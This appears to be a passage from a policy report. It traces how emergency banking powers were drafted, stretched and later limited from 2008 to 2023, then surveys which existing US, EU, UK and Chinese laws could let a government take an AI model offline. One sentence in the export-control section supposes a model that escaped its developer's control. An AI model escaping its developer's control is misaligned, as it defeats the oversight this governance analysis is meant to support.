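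Ministers defended the timetable by arguing that prolonged uncertainty over who owned the bank might start another run. Anthony Bradley, a constitutional lawyer, challenged this in evidence for the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast Track Legislation* (2009), asking why MPs could not have come back to the bill the next day. His question was fair, since the Treasury had already been guaranteeing Northern Rock's deposits for five months.

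The act did not name Northern Rock. The Treasury drafted it in general terms to avoid the slower procedure required for bills that single out particular private interests, in which the people affected can petition Parliament. The Chancellor, Alistair Darling, told MPs that the government had no present intention of using the act to nationalise any other bank, according to UK Parliament's record of the bill.

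Seven months later, the Treasury used the February act on Bradford & Bingley. On 29 September, while Parliament was in recess, it made the transfer order, laid it before Parliament and brought it into force. HM Treasury's *The Bradford & Bingley plc Transfer of Securities and Property etc. Order 2008* repeats the act's financial stability test almost word for word as the reason for the transfer, without describing the evidence. Another order, HM Treasury's *The Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander Limited Transfer of Certain Rights and Liabilities* (2008), moved savings accounts out of the British arm of a failing Icelandic bank at 12.15 pm on 8 October. If the act had covered only Northern Rock, ministers would have needed new legislation for each of these banks.

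The main powers lapsed on 20 February 2009, eight days after Parliament's replacement for them, the Banking Act 2009, became law. HM Treasury's *Banking Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009) describe the Act as Britain's first permanent regime for failing banks. The Act gave the authorities a set of objectives, a defined trigger and three main options: selling the bank to a private buyer, moving its business to a temporary "bridge bank", or taking it into public ownership. Officials had begun consulting on these reforms in January 2008, before they wrote the Northern Rock bill.

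### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were private companies that Congress had chartered to buy and guarantee mortgages. By 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of American mortgages and had little capital to absorb losses. Their share prices collapsed in July, and Paulson asked Congress for authority to support them financially with no fixed dollar limit. He compared this authority to a bazooka and told senators that if markets knew he had it, he might never have to use it.

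President George W. Bush signed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act on 30 July. It let the Treasury buy shares and debt of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until the end of 2009, once the Secretary had made an emergency finding. The only cap on these purchases was the national debt limit. The Act also created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which could put either company into conservatorship, taking over the powers of its directors and shareholders while the business kept running. The grounds for doing so included an unsafe financial condition, too little capital and the consent of the company's own board. A company had 30 days to ask a court to remove the conservator, but courts could not otherwise restrain the conservator's use of its powers.

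The government used its new powers within six weeks. On 6 September the regulator took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with the consent of their boards, a step Paulson had planned as a surprise. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9 percent of its ordinary shares for a token price. By late September, as Posner and Vermeule note, the Treasury was also directing the companies to buy more mortgage securities. Congress had passed the measure to reassure investors, but it also gave the government a way to support the entire mortgage market.

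The end date on the Treasury's purchasing power was a weaker limit than it appeared. On 24 December 2009, a week before the power expired, the Treasury amended its agreements so that its commitment to each company would grow with the company's losses for the next three years. Congress had set a deadline for making commitments but had not stopped the Treasury from enlarging existing ones just before it.

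Another part of the same act had the opposite problem. Congress authorised up to $300 billion of loan guarantees to help some 400,000 homeowners refinance mortgages they could not afford, but, according to Wallach, it attached so many restrictions that only a few hundred people applied.

### The Treasury's three-page draft

Over the summer, the Treasury avoided asking Congress for wider powers to rescue banks. Officials expected Democratic leaders to refuse a Republican administration unless the emergency was obvious, and an explicit refusal would have left the Treasury and the Fed weaker. After Lehman Brothers failed and investors pulled their money out of money market funds, Paulson and Bernanke decided to risk asking. They met congressional leaders on the evening of 18 September and warned them of a new Great Depression. Two days later, the Treasury sent Congress an 849-word bill.

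The U.S. Treasury's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) would have let the Secretary buy mortgages, and securities based on them, from any financial institution headquartered in the United States. He could set the terms and ignore the usual rules on public contracts. The $700 billion limit applied to the amount held at any one time, so the Treasury could sell assets and use the proceeds to buy more. The Secretary had to consider only two things, market stability and taxpayer protection. Section 8 made his decisions "non-reviewable and committed to agency discretion", so no court or administrative agency could review them.

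Paulson wanted to exclude the courts because a lawsuit could hold up purchases while banks were failing. Legislators of both parties were appalled. Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate banking committee, said the plan put the Constitution at risk as well as the economy. Paulson replied that he had meant the draft as a starting point, and that it would have been "presumptuous" of the Treasury to design its own oversight. He may have been sincere, but section 8 went beyond leaving oversight to Congress, because it barred court review.

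### What Congress changed

Over the next two weeks, Congress expanded the Treasury's three-page draft into a long statute. The table compares the draft with the act as passed.

| Subject | Treasury draft, 20 September | Act, 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| What the Treasury could buy | Mortgage-related assets | Mortgage-related assets, and any other financial instrument if buying it was necessary for market stability |
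| Money | $700 billion at once | $250 billion at first, then $350 billion, then $700 billion |
| Reports to Congress | After three months, then twice a year | Within 60 days, then every 30 days |
| Oversight bodies | None | An oversight board, a special inspector general, a congressional panel and continuous audits by the Government Accountability Office |
| Court review | None | Courts could set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions but could rarely issue injunctions |
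| End date | Two years after enactment | 31 December 2009, which the Treasury could extend to 3 October 2010 |

Because the money came in instalments, Congress had a second, limited chance to review the fund. To raise the limit from $250 billion to $350 billion, the president had only to certify that the Treasury needed the money. To get the rest, he had to send Congress a plan and wait 15 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution to stop him. Congress wrote special rules to keep either chamber from delaying a vote. But the president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses. In January 2009 a vote to block the second half of the money failed.

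Congress struck a similar balance on court review, restoring the courts' power to declare a purchase unlawful but leaving them little power to stop one in time. The text published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office applied the ordinary test of American administrative law, under which a judge can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or contrary to law. But a court could issue an injunction against the purchase programme only to remedy a violation of the Constitution. Even then, the injunction would be suspended automatically for three days, and for longer if the Treasury asked a higher court to keep it on hold. A judge had to rule on any request for a temporary restraining order within three days.

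Some of the new oversight was also less independent than it sounds. The *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* put the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Fed on the board that would review the Treasury's decisions, although the Secretary could not lead it. The inspector general and the congressional panel were more independent of the programme.

### Two votes in the House

On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, although Paulson, Bush, both presidential candidates and the leaders of both parties in the House had supported it. Many Republicans thought any bailout would damage the free market, and some Democrats refused to help the bankers they blamed for the crisis. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 778 points that day, about 7 percent.

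Senate leaders then added to the bill about $150 billion of mostly unrelated tax breaks and an increase in the deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000. The Senate passed this version by a wide margin on 1 October. The House approved it 263 to 171 on 3 October, and Bush signed it the same day.

Posner and Vermeule think the episode supports their view that legislators yield to the executive in a crisis. They stress that the final act gave the Treasury more power to buy assets than Paulson had requested, and that the new oversight bodies could not compel the Treasury to do anything. Wallach gives Congress more credit, pointing to the long debates and the conditions that legislators secured before the first vote. The market fall clearly frightened members who had voted no, but much of it had reversed by the next day, and the Senate had also added tax breaks they could point to back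 in their districts, so it is hard to say how many votes the fall changed by itself.

### From mortgage assets to bank shares and car loans

The Treasury abandoned its plan to buy mortgage securities almost as soon as it had the money. Officials would have had to set prices for thousands of complicated assets, and the markets were deteriorating too quickly for that. Buying the securities at a fair price would also have given banks cash but no additional capital to absorb losses, whereas buying new shares in the banks would increase their capital.

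On 13 October Paulson summoned the heads of nine large banks to Washington and told them that the Treasury would invest $125 billion in their preferred shares. Another $125 billion for smaller banks would use up the rest of the first instalment. When the chief executive of Wells Fargo objected, Paulson reportedly warned him that the bank's regulator would declare it short of capital the next day. All nine signed within hours. A month later Paulson announced that the fund, named the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), would not buy mortgage assets.

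His legal basis was the second half of the definition of "troubled assets", which covered any financial instrument whose purchase the Secretary judged necessary for market stability, after consulting the chair of the Fed and notifying Congress in writing. That included preferred shares. Bank shares would have been very hard to fit into the Treasury's own draft, which covered only mortgages and related instruments. The wider language came from Congress, where a discussion draft had already included "any other financial instrument". The Congressional Research Service describes the same widening in *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil*.

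In December the White House asked Congress for a separate law to support General Motors and Chrysler, which were running out of cash, but the bill died in the Senate. On 19 December Bush announced that the companies would get loans from TARP instead. A loan could count as a financial instrument, but the act also required the recipient to be a "financial institution". Congress had defined this as "any institution, including, but not limited to" banks, credit unions, securities dealers and insurers. Treasury lawyers relied on the words "not limited to", although every example on the list was a financial business.

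### Needed flexibility or a bait and switch

Gary Ackerman, a Democratic congressman, told Paulson that TARP was the second-largest bait and switch in history, after the case for invading Iraq. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, testified that the Treasury had broken no specific requirement, but that spending nothing on asset purchases was hard to reconcile with the spirit or the letter of the law.

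Paulson answered that the facts had changed since mid-September and that he would never apologise for changing his approach to match them. He had told the leaders of both parties about the share purchases before committing to them. Spencer Bachus, the senior Republican on the House financial services committee, said that legislators had written the final text specifically to allow such purchases. Wallach thinks the record supports Paulson.

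The act's wording strongly supports Paulson's case for buying bank shares, but it is less clear that most members of Congress had agreed to the purchases. Phillip Swagel, one of Paulson's senior officials, later explained that if the Treasury had openly asked for money to invest in banks, opponents would have called it nationalisation and House Republicans would have overwhelmingly voted against it. Swagel maintains that the Treasury avoided this opposition by luck rather than by design. Even so, the act may have passed partly because many members expected a different programme.

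The switch also weakened the clauses Democrats had secured on helping homeowners avoid foreclosure, which had most force where the Treasury owned the mortgages. Paulson acknowledged that if he had bought mortgage securities, he would have had to take steps to prevent foreclosures on the underlying loans. Once he bought bank shares instead, there were no mortgages for that duty to cover. He resisted spending the fund on foreclosure relief, arguing that it differed from the "original investment intent", although he had just dropped the original plan himself. Maxine Waters, a California congresswoman, told him that the promise of foreclosure relief had won votes in the Congressional Black Caucus.

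The car loans are harder to defend as flexibility. Congress had considered lending public money to the carmakers and failed to approve it, and the administration went ahead under an older, vaguer permission. Treating carmakers as "financial institutions" also stretched the law's wording further than the bank investments had. In the loans' favour, they were only bridge loans that left the companies' longer-term future to the next administration, and Congress could still block the second half of the fund in January.

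### What the hurry gained and lost

The Treasury won enough votes for its new powers by drafting them during the panic. Officials were likely right that Congress would have refused in the summer. The pressure also gave legislators some leverage, because Paulson needed their agreement within days and could not hold out for section 8. The British government, by contrast, had a secure majority in the Commons and accepted only two of the four recommendations from the Lords committee on delegated powers.

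Most of the problems came from clauses that nobody had time to think through. One late addition to the American act, made at the FDIC's request, cancelled certain private contracts that got in the way of deals involving the agency. Within days it became relevant to Citigroup's claim that Wells Fargo had wrongly outbid it for Wachovia. Citigroup had sought $60 billion and eventually settled for $100 million. Wallach finds no sign that the drafters had that dispute in mind. In Britain, the Treasury used the Northern Rock bill to give itself the power to rewrite the laws on building societies (lenders owned by their members). The House of Lords committee complained that this power had little to do with the rest of the bill and had no time limit.

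A detailed statute written a year before Paulson's draft might well have authorised the wrong remedy, since the one he chose went out of date within about three weeks of the draft. The FDIC's systemic risk exception had existed since 1991, but officials still had to stretch it to cover a whole industry. Legislators could reasonably have left the choice of remedy open and still settled in advance how quickly a court must rule, who reports to whom, how to value a seized company and when the power ends. Britain worked out many of those matters for its 2009 act over a year of consultation, and drafters of AI powers could do the same before an incident.

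The House of Lords Constitution Committee accepted in 2009 that governments would sometimes need to rush a bill through. As a safeguard, it recommended that the minister responsible should have to explain in an oral statement to the House of Lords why the bill could not go through at the normal speed (UK Parliament, *Constitution Committee sets out fast track legislation proposals*, 2009).

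## How were the powers cut back afterwards, and did the limits hold?

Congress cut back nearly every power that American officials had stretched in 2008. The October 2008 rescue act barred officials from repeating the money market fund guarantee, and the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act of July 2010 restricted most of the other powers. In exchange, Dodd-Frank gave officials a standing power to wind down large financial firms, which they have never used. Two crises have since tested the limits, the pandemic in 2020 and a run on regional banks in March 2023.

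| Power | What officials did with it in 2008 | What the law allows now |
|---|---|---|
| Section 13(3) | Lent to single firms as well as whole markets | Loans only through programmes open to a broad class of solvent borrowers, with the Treasury Secretary's approval |
| Systemic risk exception | Helped banks that were still open, and guaranteed debt across the industry | Help only in winding up a bank that the FDIC has already taken over |
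| Guarantees of bank debt | Issued under the systemic risk exception | A separate programme that needs a vote in Congress |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | Guaranteed money market funds | No such guarantees |
| Buying bank shares | Bought shares under the rescue act | No standing power |

### Fed loans for markets, not for single firms

Section 13(3) used to let the Fed lend to any person or company. It now allows loans only to participants in a "program or facility with broad-based eligibility". A programme does not qualify if it is meant to help "a single and specific company" avoid bankruptcy, as the AIG loan was, or if the Fed structures it to take assets off one company's balance sheet, as it did for Bear Stearns.

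The Treasury Secretary must approve each programme in advance, and insolvent firms cannot borrow. The Fed must value all collateral and make sure it is enough to protect taxpayers from losses. Within seven days of authorising a loan, the Fed must send two congressional committees its justification, the borrower's name, the terms and the expected cost. It must then update them every 30 days.

Dodd-Frank made the Treasury Secretary's approval a legal requirement, but this changed practice less than the other conditions did. In *Guarantor of Last Resort* (2019), the law professor Kathryn Judge notes that, by insiders' accounts, the Fed would not have helped Bear Stearns or AIG without the Secretary's agreement.

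Congress left the Fed to define the new terms, which took more than five years. The Fed's first draft, in December 2013, mostly repeated the act. Critics pointed out that a ban on helping "a single and specific company" might let the Fed put two failing firms into one programme. The Federal Reserve (2015) closed that gap in its final rule. A programme must serve an identifiable market or sector, at least five borrowers must qualify under all its terms, and its purpose cannot be to save one or more specific firms. The Fed stated that the rule would not permit loans like those to Bear Stearns and AIG, even through a single programme covering both. Most of the broad programmes of 2008 would still be legal under the rule.

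The act treated a firm as insolvent only if it was already in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. The Fed's rule added firms that had generally failed to pay undisputed debts over the previous 90 days, and allowed the Fed to judge a firm insolvent from the firm's accounts. Senator David Vitter was among those who had asked for a broader definition, as the Federal Reserve (2015) acknowledged in a letter to him. The rule also requires a penalty rate of interest, and each programme ends after a year unless five Board members and the Treasury Secretary agree to renew it.

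In its final rule on emergency lending, the Fed rejected a proposal to require that Congress approve every programme. Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the House financial services committee, complained that the rule left "the door wide open to future taxpayer-funded bailouts", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending*. The House had passed a bill that November to restrict the Fed further, but it did not become law. Jerome Powell, who became Fed chair in 2018, opposed cutting the Fed's powers further because it needed "to be able to respond flexibly and nimbly", the Congressional Research Service reports.

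These limits would not have settled the argument over Lehman Brothers. A special loan to Lehman alone would now be illegal, but Ball argues that Lehman could have borrowed from the programme for securities dealers, a kind of programme the rule still allows. The Fed would have had to decide whether Lehman was solvent, and on Ball's estimates that was uncertain. Officials could still have chosen whether to lend, but if they had lent, they would have had to explain the decision to Congress within a week.

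### Guarantees that need a vote in Congress

Dodd-Frank narrowed the FDIC's systemic risk exception in two ways (Olmem 2023, *From FDICIA to Silicon Valley Bank*). The Treasury Secretary must now make the systemic risk finding about a particular bank that the FDIC has taken over as receiver, so officials can no longer base it on the condition of the banking system as a whole. Any help must also be for winding up that bank. The FDIC could not use the exception today to guarantee Citigroup's assets while Citigroup stayed open, or to guarantee new debt across the industry.

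For industry-wide guarantees, Congress created a separate procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Federal Reserve System Provisions* (2023). Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's must first find that a "liquidity event" exists. This is either an exceptional and broad loss of the ability to sell or borrow against assets on normal terms, or an unusual and significant drop in unsecured credit. The Treasury Secretary must consent in writing and, after consulting the president, set a maximum amount. The FDIC can issue guarantees only after the president asks Congress to approve the plan and both chambers pass a joint resolution.

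Congress tried to make its own part quick. If the Senate is away, it must reconvene within two days of receiving the request. From the fourth day to the seventh, any senator can move to take up the resolution. Debate is limited to ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster, and no amendments are allowed. Four days is still a long time in a panic, since Bear Stearns lost most of its ready funds in one day. The fast-track rules also apply only to the Senate, but the House was the chamber that voted down the rescue bill in September 2008.

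### The power to wind up large firms

In 2008, officials facing the collapse of an investment bank or an insurer had to choose between ordinary bankruptcy and a rescue. The main new power Dodd-Frank gave them in return for the new limits was a third option, the Orderly Liquidation Authority. It gives the FDIC the kind of power over other large financial firms that it already had over failed banks.

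Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's must recommend putting the firm into receivership, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the president. If the firm objects, a court has 24 hours to rule. The FDIC can then sell the firm's assets, move its business to a temporary "bridge" company and borrow from a Treasury fund to keep essential operations going. In the usual plan, only the parent company enters receivership, while the subsidiaries that serve customers stay open. Losses pass up to the parent and fall first on its shareholders, then on its bondholders, whose bonds the FDIC writes down or turns into shares.

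Nobody knows whether this would work in a general panic. *Managing the Next Financial Crisis* (2018), written for the Group of Thirty, an international body of central bankers, financiers and economists, praises the idea but warns that the financial system as a whole may not have enough capital to absorb every loss. It also doubts that politicians would let the losses fall where the law puts them, and cites Italy. In November 2015 Italy imposed losses on investors in four small banks, many of them ordinary savers. After a public outcry and the suicide of a pensioner, the government set up a fund to compensate them. In 2017 the European Commission allowed a much larger bank, Monte dei Paschi di Siena, an exception to the new European rules, and the Italian government again compensated small investors.

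American officials had a possible chance to use their version in March 2023 but did not. Olmem suggests several reasons: the power does not cover insured banks themselves, one of the two failed banks had no parent company, and officials had little time to try something new.

### 2020: Congress lifts the limits and restores them

When the pandemic froze markets in March 2020, the Fed again turned to section 13(3). Its programmes supported small and medium-sized businesses, money market funds, consumer lending, and corporate and municipal borrowing, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Fed's Emergency Lending Powers Explained*. The rule against helping single firms did little to slow the Fed, because the pandemic hit whole markets at once.

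The most novel programme bought corporate bonds, including bonds that investors already held. The Fed announced it on 23 March under section 13(3), which covers discounting notes and bills for borrowers who cannot get credit elsewhere. That wording fits buying bonds from investors poorly. Four days later Congress supplied a firmer basis in the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law. The Act gave the Treasury up to $454 billion to support Fed programmes and expressly mentioned purchases in secondary markets, where investors trade existing bonds. Seligson (2025) traces the programme's legal foundation to the two statutes together.

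The CARES Act also lifted two of the limits on guarantees until 31 December 2020. It approved an FDIC guarantee programme in advance and suspended the ban on guaranteeing money market funds. The agencies used neither permission. Congress lifted the limits through ordinary legislation, so the fast-track procedure remains untested.

A money fund guarantee was less necessary in 2020 because the Fed was already lending to banks that bought the funds' assets. It had done the same in 2008, and Judge considers that earlier program effectively a guarantee, since banks could borrow the full price of the assets and did not have to repay the shortfall if the assets lost value. In 2020 the Treasury put up $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover losses on the new version. Congress had barred that fund from guaranteeing money market funds but had not barred this form of support, which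 had much the same effect.

The expiry dates worked better. By November 2020 markets had recovered, though the pandemic was far from over. That month the Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, declined to extend the programmes that relied on CARES Act money, although the Fed wanted to keep them. In December Congress took back most of the unused money and barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to back the same programmes again, with one exception.

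### March 2023: Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

On Friday 10 March 2023, California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth-largest US bank. Its customers were mostly technology companies and other businesses financed by venture capital, and about 80 percent of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit of $250,000. The FDIC tried to sell the bank quickly and failed. On Sunday, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had a similar share of uninsured deposits. The same day, the FDIC and the Fed recommended using the systemic risk exception for both banks, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it, which meant that all depositors at both banks would be repaid in full.

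The whole process took about two days, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) review *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), even though it involved four votes by two boards, a decision by the Treasury Secretary and consultation with the president. GAO judged that the rescue had probably helped. Withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed in the following week and then stabilised, though GAO could not tell what would have happened without the rescue.

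Also on Sunday, the Fed created the Bank Term Funding Program under section 13(3). The programme lent to any eligible bank for up to a year, against bonds valued at face value even where rising interest rates had lowered their market price. Banks could therefore meet withdrawals without selling bonds at a loss. The Treasury pledged $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover any losses the Fed made on the loans.

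Officials followed the Dodd-Frank limits closely. Both banks were already in receivership when Yellen acted, and she decided each case separately. Shareholders and unsecured bondholders got no protection. Instead of trying to revive the industry-wide guarantee of 2008, officials offered a lending programme open to all eligible banks. Olmem concludes that the 2010 amendments succeeded in that respect, making investors bear more of the cost.

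The limits were much less successful at making large depositors bear losses, which Congress had wanted since 1991. Uninsured depositors lost money in 43 percent of bank failures from 1992 to 2007, but in only 6 percent from 2008 to 2022. Olmem attributes much of the change to the higher deposit insurance limit, which Congress raised temporarily in 2008 and made permanent in Dodd-Frank. The higher limit made paying off insured depositors more expensive, so a sale that protected all depositors was more often the cheapest choice. Congress had thus widened the FDIC's ordinary power to protect uninsured depositors, even as it narrowed the emergency power. When First Republic Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC provided more than $13 billion of assistance without needing the systemic risk exception.

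The Congressional Research Service is also less sure that the emergency was real. Its *Bank Failures* (2026) warns that officials with broad discretion may have "itchy trigger fingers". Few people had thought either bank was too big to fail, and other banks might have survived the withdrawals on their own. Protecting the uninsured depositors cost the FDIC an estimated $16.7 billion, which it recovered through a charge on 110 banks with large uninsured deposits.

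Congress responded by strengthening review without changing the power itself. A 2026 law requires a failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision of the bank, and widens GAO's review whenever officials use the exception. An earlier House bill, the *Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act*, would have required GAO to report within 60 days of a decision and again 180 days later.

### Do the limits leave officials under-armed?

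The Group of Thirty thinks the limits hamper officials, at least in the worst cases. Its report, based partly on about 30 interviews with officials and other experts, distinguishes modest shocks, such as the failure of one large firm, from systemic shocks, which raise doubts about the solvency of the whole financial sector. The post-crisis reforms have made modest shocks easier to handle. In a systemic shock, however, officials need to stop runs everywhere at once, and without guarantees they cannot buy time to work out which firms are sound.

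The United States weakened its emergency powers more than the other large economies in the report did. Britain, the euro area and Japan all let their central banks lend to some non-bank financial firms in ordinary times, while the Fed can do so only in an emergency. Japan also kept a standing power to put public capital into banks. According to the report, some people have speculated that the Fed might get round the ban on single-firm loans by creating a nominally broad programme with terms so harsh that only a firm in trouble would apply. The authors feared that this would provoke Congress into cutting the power further. They thought the limits on guarantees were harder to evade.

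Timothy Geithner co-chaired the project, and he, Bernanke and Paulson made the same argument in a joint book the following year. Their experience gives the warning weight, but they were defending the kind of discretion they had used themselves, and much of the public thought they had used it to protect Wall Street.

Critics of the rescues say the limits exist to stop a few officials from saving well-connected firms. Their strongest evidence is that the 2023 rescue, which had to follow the new rules, left shareholders with nothing, whereas Citigroup's shareholders kept their shares in 2008. But the rules did not stop officials from protecting the deposits of Silicon Valley Bank's customers, which included influential technology companies and venture capital firms. The Group of Thirty accepts that limits on rescues reduce moral hazard in normal times and that a society might reasonably prefer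 them, but it complains that few people understand what they have given up in exchange.

No event since 2010 has tested the American limits against several giant firms failing at once. In 2020 Congress supplied money and permissions within days, but bankers were not to blame for the pandemic, and legislators might be slower to help after another panic that began in finance. The failure of three large regional banks in 2023 was serious, but it was closer to the modest shock that the reforms were meant to handle.

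### Does law restrain officials in a crisis?

The same two crises bear on a disagreement about how much law constrains the executive in a crisis. Posner and Vermeule think politics constrains it far more than law does, while Wallach thinks legality still shapes what officials do and how the public judges them.

Much of the record favours Posner and Vermeule. Congress suspended its own limits on guarantees as soon as they looked likely to get in the way. In 2023 every official whose approval the law required gave it over a single weekend. The Congressional Research Service observes that the tighter conditions on Fed lending did not prevent an aggressive response in either crisis. Even the closing of the 2020 programmes was partly political, since Mnuchin decided on it after his party had lost the presidential election.

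But the limits did change how officials acted. In 2008 the Bush administration financed the carmakers by treating them as financial institutions under a vague clause. In 2020 the airlines received money that Congress had approved specifically for their industry. The Fed made no special loan to save an individual company in 2020 or 2023. In 2023 the FDIC could use the exception to protect depositors only after state regulators had closed the two banks, so the banks' owners lost their investments. These differences matter a great deal to the people who gain or lose from a rescue, and they support Wallach's argument.

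The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. When officials thought that doing nothing would be disastrous, no limit kept them from acting, and they usually found a lawful way to do it. The law had more influence over the form of the intervention, who paid for it and when it ended. Rules on those matters may therefore give a legislature more control over an emergency power than a very narrow trigger would.

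### Proposals for a standing guarantee power

Judge proposes to restore some of the lost discretion on stricter terms. Under the proposed Emergency Guarantee Authority, the Treasury Secretary could guarantee almost any kind of financial claim after finding a threat to financial stability and consulting the president. The Fed, the FDIC or another major regulator could force the Secretary to consider a guarantee, so officials would also have to defend a refusal. They could no longer blame a refusal on missing legal authority, as they did with Lehman.

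The argument for guarantees starts from why lenders run. Some run only because they expect others to, and a central bank can often calm them by lending to a healthy firm against good collateral. Others run because they doubt the firm is healthy, and a secured loan may make them more nervous because it gives the central bank first claim on the firm's best assets. A credible guarantee works in both cases because lenders no longer need to know anything about the firm they lend to.

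Two limits would balance this wide discretion. All guarantees would expire two years after the Secretary first used the power, even those issued near the end of that period, and the Secretary could not protect the same class of claims again unless Congress expressly agreed. The Secretary would also have to report to Congress, within a year of first using the power, on what had caused the panic and what reforms were needed. Any regulator that had taken part would have to sign the report or explain its disagreement.

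Others would rather strengthen the Fed. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) sets out a new framework for lending to nonbank firms. The legal scholar Hal Scott would expand the Fed's lending power and let regulators issue guarantees without going to Congress. Posner would let central banks inject capital into failing firms. Judge objects that these plans would let unelected central bankers decide who gets public money, and so risk another public backlash.

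Judge's two-year limit might be weaker than it looks. Congress would face strong pressure to extend the guarantees if markets were still fragile when the limit was reached, and officials can also act just before a deadline, as the Treasury did in 2009 when it enlarged its commitments to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The ban on repeat use is a better safeguard, because officials who want to continue must win a vote. A similar clause in an AI statute would stop officials from keeping a model offline indefinitely by issuing one temporary order after another.

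## Which existing laws let a government stop an AI model or its computing?

An American official who wanted to take a dangerous model offline in December 2026 would have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, much as the Treasury repurposed a currency fund in 2008. The possible laws cover exports, foreign transactions, defence production and communications networks. Britain's main emergency statute is broad enough to cover AI but does not mention it. The European Union and China have rules for AI models, but the European power covers only models on the market, and China's emergency guideline for AI is advisory.

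| Law | Who holds the power | Trigger | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (US, 2018) | Commerce Department | Risk of a prohibited use, such as weapons development | Transfers of weights, some foreign access, chips |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, 1977) | President | Declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Dealings with foreign persons, including cloud accounts |
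| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | President, through six agencies | Needs of the "national defense" | Chips and data centre capacity |
| Communications Act, section 706 (US, 1934) | President | War or threat of war, for wired networks | Network connections |
| AI Act, Article 93 (EU, 2024) | European Commission | Commission finds action "necessary and appropriate" | General-purpose models on the EU market |
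| Emergency Response Law (China, revised 2024) | Governments at each level | Disaster, accident, epidemic or public security incident | Equipment, premises and business activity |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK, 2004) | The Crown or senior ministers | Urgent threat of serious damage that other laws may not meet | Almost any activity in Britain |

### Export controls and the is-informed letter

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and data with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a public list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations. The rules define "export" so broadly that it can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*,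 a survey of American powers by the legal research group LawAI.

An is-informed letter lets the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a licence requirement without changing the public list. The letter tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, or for sales to a particular customer, because of the risk of a prohibited use, such as making weapons of mass destruction. The requirement takes effect as soon as the company receives the notice, which an official can give orally if a written version follows within two working days. The company must then stop the export or apply for a licence, which BIS can grant, grant with conditions or refuse. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

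BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government does not publish the letters and that wider public restrictions often follow them. In August 2022, for example, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, and BIS issued a public rule that October.

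Few emergency authorities are faster than an is-informed letter, which needs no declared emergency, hearing or vote and has no expiry date. The public usually learns of a letter only if the company discloses it. Just Security concludes that the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models most likely rested on this power, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Earlier letters restricted dealings with specific buyers, whereas this order, whose legality is disputed, covered every foreign national in the world.

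Export law is poorly suited to an AI emergency. It does not restrict American users in the United States, who could misuse a model just as easily as foreigners. It also does little about a model that its developer runs internally, unless foreign staff have access to it. Its usual triggers concern weapons and military uses, so it would be hard to apply to a model that escaped its developer's control without any foreign buyer.

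Export rules are also hard to apply to hosted models, because a user in another country receives answers while the weights stay on the provider's computers. BIS's older guidance on cloud computing treats the sale of computing capacity as a service, not as an export of the underlying software or machines. Open-weight models present a more basic obstacle because, as LawAI explains, the export rules generally do not apply to software or data that someone has made freely available to the public. BIS might therefore stop a company from sending its weights to a foreign customer but could not use the same rules once the company had published them.

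### Blocking foreign transactions

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can block or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. IEEPA is the legal basis for most American economic sanctions.

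IEEPA would work best against a foreign developer. The president could forbid American companies to sell it computing time, host its models or process its payments. IEEPA would be much harder to use against an American company whose model endangered Americans, because the threat would not come from abroad. Officials might point to foreign users or hackers, but the order would then have to concern dealings with those people, which would not obviously justify withdrawing the model completely.

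Congress has also exempted "information or informational materials" from the act, whatever their format, to protect the flow of books, films, news and the like across borders. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. An AI provider could argue that a model's answers are informational materials, and perhaps that its weights are too. The government could reply that a model is a tool, more like a machine than a book. The exemption does not cover some material that export control laws already restrict for reasons such as preventing weapons proliferation. This limit would strengthen the legal basis for an order against a model that can provide dangerous information about weapons.

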